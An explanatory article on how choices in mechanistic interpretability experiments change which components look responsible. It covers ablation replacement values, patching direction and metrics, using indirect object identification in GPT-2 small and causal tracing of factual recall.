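# How the choice of ablation, patching metric and direction changed which parts of a neural network looked responsible

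## What does an intervention on a language model involve, and what must the experimenter choose?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In its basic experiment, called an intervention, researchers change some numbers inside the network while it runs and observe the effect on the output. The more the output changes, the more important they judge the altered part to be for the task.

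Researchers have used interventions to make claims about where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and how it determines which of two people received a drink. An experimenter can change a part's output by setting it to zero, replacing it with an average, or replacing it with the same part's output on another sentence, and can then score the result in several ways. Different choices can identify different parts of the network as responsible, so a finding may depend partly on the method.

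### The network and the task

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

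The networks studied are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, which starts a running sum at that position called the residual stream. Every component reads the current sum and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head weights the positions it has access to and adds a transformed mixture of what it reads there. MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual subject of this kind of research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

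The task that recurs most often is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues filled fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects, so they could generate as many prompts with known answers as they wanted. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, because the model also gave probability to words other than the two names.

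Wang and colleagues then proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task. A circuit is a small set of components, often with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a task. The definition treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that a small part of this graph carries out the task and that the rest could be removed without harming performance on it. They usually test this by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, which they call faithfulness.

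*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term and includes a caveat in the definition: the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and measure faithfulness.

### One patching experiment, with numbers

Activation patching replaces an activation, such as the vector that a head outputs, with the value it had in another run of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. Suppose we want to know whether a particular head helps GPT-2 small find "Mary".

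1. In the clean run the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The experimenter stores what the head outputs.
2. In the corrupted run the model reads a matched prompt with the key information changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the head's output with the stored one from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes from there.

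With invented numbers, the logits might come out like this:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 14.5 | 18.0 | −3.5 |
| Patched | 15.5 | 16.9 | −1.4 |

The patch raised the logit difference by 2.1, and the whole distance between the corrupted and the clean run is 7.0. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised effect, where LD stands for logit difference:

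(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.30

A score of 0 means that the head restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean answer by itself. The experimenter repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and averages the scores over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for IOI, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average effect.

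Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss several ways to corrupt the IOI sentence. Swapping the final name, as above, changes which name is the answer and where it appears in the sentence. Using a third name instead ("Alice gave a drink to") removes the repetition, so patching picks out components that detect a repeated name. Neither corruption would reveal a head that promotes names in general, because a name is the natural continuation in every version. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the corrupted prompt defines the task "to a large extent".

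### What to put in the component's place

Ablation is the general term for disabling a component. Later components still receive a value where its output would have been, so the experimenter must choose that value.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It takes little compute and needs no second prompt. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a chosen set of prompts. It deletes only what varies across the set, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over the ABC distribution, which uses the IOI templates with three unrelated names. In ordinary IOI prompts some name always occurs twice, so an average over those would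 have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which they wanted to delete. They also averaged separately for each template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed constant.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. That prompt can be a random one from the same set or, more commonly, a matched corrupted one. Either way, the component produces the substituted value on some input.

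Gaussian noise corruption lets the experimenter make a corrupted run without having to find a matching corrupted prompt. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens ("The Eiffel Tower", say) and runs the model on the result. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, following Meng and colleagues (2022), who introduced the technique in a study of factual recall. The corrupted run then has no definite wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matched prompt to compute a logit difference.

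The most recent of these replacement values comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Li and Janson want to measure how well the model could have done without the component, and they argue that a replacement that does extra damage makes this measurement wrong. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss, where loss measures the distance from the full model's predictions. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Zero, the mean and a random draw from other prompts can never give a lower expected loss, because each is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average loss over many constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. This guarantee does not cover matched corrupted prompts, because a value taken from a matched prompt depends on the current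 prompt and may carry useful information about it.

### Which way to patch, and how narrowly

The worked example used denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation that was replaced was necessary for it. The two methods can give different lists of components for the same network.

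Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a toy circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the output, so the experimenter finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising A restores the output. Real transformers contain both arrangements, with some heads that depend on earlier heads and some redundant heads in parallel.

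The experimenter must also choose how much of the component's influence to change. Node-level patching changes everything a component sends out, so all later components read the new value. Edge-level patching changes only what it sends to one particular later component. Suppose that head A affects the output, and that head B reads from A and also affects the output. A might work only through B, or it might work directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that node-level patching gives the same result in both cases. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes the two cases.

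Wang and colleagues built their circuit with a version of this idea that they named path patching. They choose a sending head and a receiver, for instance the input to a later head or the final state of the residual stream, and then proceed in four runs:

1. Run the model on the ABC prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the ABC prompt and all other heads held at their stored IOI values. The change can now reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Note what the receiver gets.
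4. Run the IOI prompt a last time, insert the noted value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

An experimenter can divide the model even more finely by separating every complete route from input to output, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. The experimenter can also change only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, though this has its own difficulties.

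### How to score the result

The metric turns two sets of logits into one number. The table gives Zhang and Nanda's definitions for denoising and applies them to the invented patch above. To keep the arithmetic short, the last column is calculated as if "Mary" and "John" were the only possible continuations.

| Metric | Effect of the patch | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(Mary) in the patched run − P(Mary) in the corrupted run | 18% |
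| Logit difference | LD patched − LD corrupted, with LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John) | 30% |
| KL divergence | KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched), with KL(clean, x) = Σ P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P_x(t)] over all tokens t | 56% |

The same patch on the same pair of prompts thus restores a fifth, a third or more than half of the behaviour, depending on the metric. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so it barely changes when a patch moves the model slightly away from a confident wrong answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one. It penalises confident errors so heavily that it falls sharply with the first small steps away from one. It works for any task, but it also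 registers changes unrelated to the task.

The logit difference is roughly linear in what components add to the residual stream, and it cancels out anything that raises both names equally. Zhang and Nanda prefer it, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. But in the invented example, 1.1 of the 2.1 gain came from a fall in "John", and a patch that only damaged the model's confidence would produce such a fall too. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the separate logits. They are warier of accuracy and other all-or-nothing metrics in exploratory work, because a component can contribute to the right answer without pushing it over the threshold.

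For a whole circuit, researchers turn the chosen metric into a faithfulness score. Hanna and colleagues compute (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit's score matches the full model's. The value can exceed 1, typically when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, so a higher value does not always mean a closer match. To account for this, Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and report both the area under the curve, which measures performance, and the area between the curve and 1, which measures distance from the full model.

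### How algorithms search for circuits

A graph with 32,491 edges is too large to test by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm named ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt and computes the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold chosen by the researcher, ACDC permanently removes the edge and continues on the smaller graph. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found manually. But every test requires a run of the model, and Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4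 billion parameters.

Attribution methods estimate the same effects from gradients. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the estimate for an edge is the corrupted activation minus the clean one, multiplied by the gradient of the loss at the receiving component. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested EAP against ACDC in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. But EAP extrapolates linearly from a single point, so an important edge scores near zero if the loss is flat there. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs blended from the corrupted and clean prompts; five were enough in practice. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in the one-point estimate to non-linearities downstream of the patched component. They correct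 for it with a second-order term that requires one more backward pass.

Experimenters who use automated methods must still choose a replacement value. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG did best on average, and they also ran plain EAP with three different replacement values. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model (0 is best) was 0.03 with activations from corrupted prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the first variant had an advantage, because the benchmark's own test also uses activations from corrupted prompts.

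### Six choices, and seven studies that made them differently

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit, and treat the metric as a further choice.

| Choice | Options they list |
|---|---|
| Granularity: what counts as a part | heads and MLP layers; the same with each head's query, key and value inputs separate; heads and single MLP neurons; sparse features |
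| Component type: what the change touches | a node; an edge; a complete route from input to output |
| Value: what goes in | resample; zero; mean; noise |
| Token positions | all; only specified ones |
| Direction | noising; denoising |
| Set: what the experimenter replaces | the circuit; everything outside it |

The options give 384 combinations, though not all of them make sense. The result that counts as success depends on the direction of patching and the set of components patched. Noising everything outside the circuit should leave performance intact, and denoising the circuit inside a corrupted run should restore performance. Researchers use both as tests of faithfulness, but Miller and colleagues note that noising at the level of edges is stricter, because clean information can then travel only through the circuit's edges. When the circuit is denoised instead, clean information can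 also leave the circuit and continue through edges that aren't part of it.

They then compared seven well-known studies: Wang and colleagues on IOI; Conmy and colleagues on ACDC; Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias; Meng and colleagues on factual recall; Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on completing the documentation of Python functions; Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) on the task with spans of years; and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on recalling which sport an athlete plays.

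| Study | Parts | Type | Value | Positions | Direction | Set replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | heads, neurons | node | resample (clean) | all | denoising | circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | layers | node | resample (clean) | specific | denoising | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | heads | path to find, node to test | mean | specific | noising | everything else |
| Conmy and colleagues | heads, MLPs | edge | resample (corrupted) | all | noising | everything else |
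| Heimersheim and Janiak | heads | node | resample (clean) | specific to find, all to test | denoising | circuit |
| Hanna, Liu and Variengien | heads, MLPs | path | resample (corrupted) | all | noising | everything else |
| Nanda and colleagues | heads, MLPs | path | resample (corrupted) | specific | noising | everything else |

No two studies in the table made all the same choices. Two of them also changed method between finding their circuit and testing it. Wang and colleagues searched along paths and then evaluated whole nodes, while Heimersheim and Janiak searched at specific token positions and then evaluated at all positions. Researchers have not since settled on a standard method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists zero, mean and resample ablation as ways to trace a circuit, and uses zero ablation in its worked example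 on a network that reconstructs images.

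## Why can two reasonable interventions disagree about the same component?

Two researchers can ablate the same component on the same prompts, make no mistakes, and still disagree about how much it matters. Much of the disagreement comes from the replacement value, which determines what information the ablation removes and can also add information that distorts what later components compute. Patching direction is a separate source of disagreement.

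### What each replacement deletes

A component's output usually carries several kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model completes with "Germany". Some parts of the model may respond to Merkel, others to the fact that the sentence is about a political leader, and others to the fact that the answer should be a country. Zero ablation removes all of this information from a component's output. Resampling from "Joe Biden is the leader of" removes only what distinguishes Merkel from Biden, since both sentences are about leaders of countries.

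Mean ablation also preserves whatever is constant across its reference prompts. Miller and colleagues consider this useful for studying a narrow task, because it leaves the model's general handling of grammar intact. But neither method can detect a component whose output is the same on every reference prompt, however much the model depends on it.

Zero ablation does detect such components, but its results are harder to interpret because zero is an arbitrary value, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation for its main measurements, repeats them with mean ablation. Zero ablation also has variants. When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave its output at the first position unchanged, because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt and attention heads may read from it when no other token is relevant.

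### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a model's output is the sum of the outputs of three components, and we measure the effect of an ablation as the average squared change in that sum. Component A outputs 4 or 6 equally often, B always outputs 5, and C outputs −2 or 2 equally often.

Zeroing A changes the output by 4 or by 6, so the mean squared change is (16 + 36) / 2 = 26. Zeroing C always changes the output by 2, so its mean squared change is 4. Mean ablation replaces A with 5, which is always off by 1, so the mean squared change falls to 1. C's mean is 0, so its mean squared change is still 4. With resample ablation, a random draw matches the original value half the time. Otherwise, it is off by 2 for A and by 4 for C, so the mean squared changes are 2 and 8.

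| Replacement | A (4 or 6) | B (always 5) | C (−2 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 25 | 4 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A looks 6.5 times as important as C under zero ablation, but C looks four times as important as A under mean or resample ablation. The ranking reverses because, with this loss, mean ablation measures the variance of a component's output, resample ablation measures twice the variance, and zero ablation measures the variance plus the square of the mean. A has a large mean and varies little, while C varies more around a mean of zero. B's output has no variance, so only zero ablation shows an effect for it.

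Patching from a matched corrupted prompt can give yet another result. If the corrupted prompt always switches A and C to their other values, patching A has an effect of 4 and patching C has an effect of 16. If it differs from the original only in the part that C responds to, patching A has no effect.

The example also shows why zero is arbitrary. We could rewrite the network so that A writes −1 or 1 and the next layer adds a fixed 5. The new network computes the same output for every input, but zeroing A now produces an error of 1 instead of 26.

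The same kind of disagreement also occurs in real models. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, using six replacement values. They measured the effect as the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and compared each ranking with the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, which they considered the best of the earlier methods.

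| Replacement | Average cost per component | Rank correlation with matched corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The zero-ablation ranking is the clear outlier. The correlations show how much the methods disagree, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true importance of these components.

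The choice of replacement value can matter more when an experimenter replaces most of the model at once. For circuits found with its own method, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the components' measured necessity varied by only seven points across zero, mean and resample ablation. When only those components were left intact, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros elsewhere and in 3% with resampled values. Zero ablation did the least damage of the three in this second test but the most on average in Li and Janson's test of single components, so we can't assume that one replacement value is always more damaging than another.

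### A network whose circuit is known in advance

Researchers can get around the missing ground truth by building a network whose algorithm they know exactly. A tool called Tracr does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested circuit-finding algorithms on two such networks, and Miller and colleagues later used both. The first, Reverse, outputs a sequence backwards. The second, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x", so the input y, x, z, x, w gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

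X-Proportion has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, but it uses only the input, the first layer's MLP, the second layer's head and the output. The edge in question runs directly from the input to the second layer's head. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the model uses this edge only to get the position of each token.

Positions are the same in every input, so when an edge carries positional information, resample ablation replaces it with the same information. The output doesn't change, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, so the edge has to be included.

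Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms that all used or approximated resample ablation, but their reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, and none of the algorithms fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly in both networks. Miller and colleagues also changed two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes, which may account for some of those two algorithms' improvement. The third, ACDC, already worked on edges, so it provides the clearest comparison.

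Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. In X-Proportion, the researcher must decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues see the same decision in IOI. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that as given and asks how the model chooses between names.

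### The case for one best constant

Li and Janson argue that one choice is better than the others if the question is how well the model could have done without the component. The constant that optimal ablation uses is

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where X is a prompt drawn from the task, M(X) is the full model's prediction, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A's output fixed at a, and L is the distance between the two predictions. The component's importance is the expected loss at a*.

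They argue that an ablation should change only the component's value, and that the new value should contain no information about the current prompt. Many values meet both conditions. If one of them causes more loss than another, the extra loss can't come from the component's absence, since it is equally absent in both cases. They conclude that the lowest loss among these values is the right measure.

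Li and Janson call the damage from missing information *deletion* and the damage from misleading information *spoofing*. They illustrate the difference with a model that has two inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

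In the example with A, B and C, the optimal constants are the means. Li and Janson show that this holds whenever the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in the component's output. Otherwise, the mean can be a much worse choice than the optimal constant. Suppose that a later component squares C's output. The result is 4 for every input, whatever the sign of C's output. Mean ablation sets C to 0, a value it never produces, and gives a loss of 16. The optimal constant is 2 or −2, which gives a loss of 0.

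The two papers disagree about component B. Zeroing B increases the loss by 25. By Li and Janson's definition, all of that increase is spoofing, because B never carried any information about the input. Miller and colleagues' reasoning would make it a legitimate finding for anyone who wants the explanation to cover B's constant contribution. Optimal ablation gives the right answer to Li and Janson's question, but other questions are also reasonable.

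The researcher must also decide what may stay constant. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each token position when they ablated single components, but one constant for all positions when they searched for circuits. The positional edge in X-Proportion should be unnecessary with separate constants, which can preserve positional information, and necessary with a single constant, which can't.

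Their circuit results are strong by their own measure. They searched for circuits with a new method, uniform gradient sampling, which learns the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit and can train the constants at the same time. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling.

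Li and Janson also compared optimised circuits with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual circuit for IOI, and 42% less for the task with spans of years. Under the other methods, optimised circuits had 84–85% less loss than the manual one on IOI and 70–84% less on the other task, despite being smaller. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the manual circuits contain the important components and that other ablations make them look worse than they are. This inference depends on already trusting the manual circuits, which is part of what an ablation is supposed to test.

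To test whether trained constants could teach the model a new way to do the task, Li and Janson trained constants for random circuits of similar size. On IOI, the random circuits had a loss of 2.723, against 0.176 for the optimised circuit, so the constants alone could not produce the behaviour. They did help somewhat, since the random circuits had a loss of 4.529 with means instead of trained constants. The test used only 200 training batches instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller test suggested that longer training would not have helped the random circuits much.

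Li and Janson acknowledge a subtler version of this problem, which is that optimal ablation may bring out a mechanism that the model has but doesn't normally use for the task. They think models are unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. This argument is weaker for IOI, where GPT-2 small is known to have backup heads that take over when others fail. They also concede that some spoofing can remain, since a component that always conveys specific information may have no neutral value.

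Optimal ablation had mixed results in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Optimal constants did no better than means on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 they cut the distance from the full model's behaviour from 0.21 to 0.11. Mueller and colleagues trained the constants separately from the circuit search to save compute, so they didn't test the joint procedure that Li and Janson recommend.

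They also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could score the edges against the true circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with corrupted prompts. Corrupted prompts did slightly worse than the alternatives here, although they had done best in the tests that used corrupted prompts. This result comes from one small model, but it fits Miller and colleagues' warning about matching the method to the test.

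### Why noising and denoising pick out different components

The direction of patching can change the result even when the prompts and replacement values stay the same. Logic gates can describe Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit precisely. A component R depends on two inputs, P and Q, each of which is 1 for a clean signal and 0 for a corrupted one. The table shows R's output for an AND gate, which needs both signals; an OR gate, which needs at least one; and a simple sum.

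| R computes | Clean run | Noise P | Noise Q | Corrupted run | Denoise P | Denoise Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P AND Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P OR Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P + Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses the inputs to the OR gate and denoising misses those to the AND gate, but both find the inputs to the sum.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, while restoring either word or the head alone leaves another input corrupted. A successful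 denoising experiment can therefore identify a point that the information passes through but miss the components that put it there.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how search algorithms, most of which use noising, miss inputs to an OR gate. ACDC removes the first input it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because the first is gone. The search order therefore determines which input it keeps. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect separately, so it misses both.

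Their remedy is to run both directions. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and a sum if both do. To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. As the labels predict, removing a second edge made little further difference at AND gates, removing one edge had little effect at OR gates, and the damage at sums grew with each edge removed. OR gates mostly joined heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, while AND gates joined heads with different roles.

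The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced the number of differing edges by about 22 for ACDC and by about 90 for a method that learns which edges to keep. Removing the combined circuit from the model also hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit left out fewer alternative paths.

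The gate labels are less reliable. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising one, some sums will look like AND gates, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits at similar sizes. The proportions of the gates also varied with the search algorithm, so they can't be treated as a property of GPT-2 small. The combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary noising circuits, which led Chen and colleagues to describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. This lack of improvement is expected from the gate account, because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, and a standard faithfulness test therefore can't detect that the other is missing.

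### How much of the disagreement is about the task?

If the ablation partly defines the task, two conflicting results may both be correct answers to different questions. The X-Proportion experiment and changing the corrupted prompt are both clear examples.

Miller and colleagues' account can't explain every disagreement, though. Mean and resample ablation over the same prompts keep the same constants and delete the same varying information, so on that account they should define the same task. But Li and Janson's best IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges had a loss of 0.264 with means and 1.779 with resampling, nearly seven times as much. On the task with spans of years, the losses were closer, at 0.033 and 0.056.

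Li and Janson attribute the difference between the tasks to the wording of the prompts. The year prompts all share one template, so a random replacement comes from a sentence with almost the same words in the same places. IOI prompts use many templates, and a replacement from another template brings in information about unrelated words at nearly every position. The extra loss on IOI comes mostly from this unrelated information, so it is weak evidence of which components identify the indirect object.

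A gap between zero and mean ablation may reflect a constant contribution that a researcher could reasonably include or leave out. A gap between mean and resample ablation over the same prompts needs another explanation, and the first thing to check is whether the inserted values caused the effect. Makou and colleagues found one such case, where a small advantage looked like specialisation under resample ablation but disappeared under both zero and mean ablation.

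## How did the corruption method and the metric change where facts seemed to be stored?

An influential claim about where language models store facts depends on corrupting a model's inputs with Gaussian noise, which creates inputs that no text could produce. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a denoising method called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the model recalls facts about a subject in its middle MLP layers, while it processes the last token of the subject's name.

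### How causal tracing pointed to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. The researchers added noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, which cut this average to 8.5%. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured each place's importance by how much the probability of the right answer rose.

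Restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The late-layer effect was expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. At the last subject token, restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed.

The outputs of MLP layers and attention layers were restored separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so ten consecutive layers were restored at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 points, while attention layers recovered only 1.6.

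In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Clean information in the low layers therefore seemed to affect the answer through the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

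They proposed that each middle MLP layer reads a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This proposal specifies a type of component, a range of layers and a token position, and the evidence for each could depend on the method.

Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the corruption by drawing the noise from other distributions and by also corrupting the token after the subject. The pattern remained, but every variant used noise rather than putting another real subject in the prompt. Some individual facts also departed from the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

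### Replacing the noise with real names

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with token replacement, in which the corrupted prompt names a different real subject. They built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, as with the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. For comparison, they ran the noise method on the same prompts.

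Restoring five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token had an effect that peaked clearly near layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise. The peak barely stood out with token replacement, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, and the disparity was similar in GPT-2 large.

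The gap may arise because the two methods delete different information. Swapping in the Kinkakuji Temple preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in a city, while noise can destroy it. But that information should mostly cancel out of the logit difference, and the gap appeared there too, so its loss can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms by creating off-distribution activations. Their direct evidence, which they call tentative, comes from indirect object identification rather than factual recall. They say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated, but they later say that noise could conceivably produce illusory results.

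Zhang and Nanda also found a case in which token replacement gave the sharper peak. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two solved arithmetic problems and a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effect was up to four times as concentrated with token replacement. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

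The arithmetic task also shows how a metric can make a peak look more pronounced. In an earlier study of the task, Stolfo and colleagues (2023) used a score that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Token replacement usually makes that probability tiny, so dividing by it turns small differences between layers into very large ones.

Noise also made the effect look less localised when Li and Janson compared it with a form of optimal ablation. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant, trained so that the restored component could recover as much of the answer's probability as possible. At the last token of the prompt in GPT-2 XL, the best window of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability under optimal ablation and 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% under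 optimal ablation and 7.0% under noise. The optimal ablation figures are best cases because the constant was trained to maximise recovery, and the comparison concerns attention at the end of the prompt, not the disputed MLP site. Still, together with the arithmetic results, it shows that noise does not always exaggerate localisation.

### How the metric changed the important token

Meng and colleagues' claim about position requires that the last subject token matter more than the rest of the name. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring MLP outputs at every token position in GPT-2 XL. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

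| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looked more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability under token replacement. With logit difference, its lead was only 22%, and the middle tokens looked more important under noise. Probability also gave more weight to the last token with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

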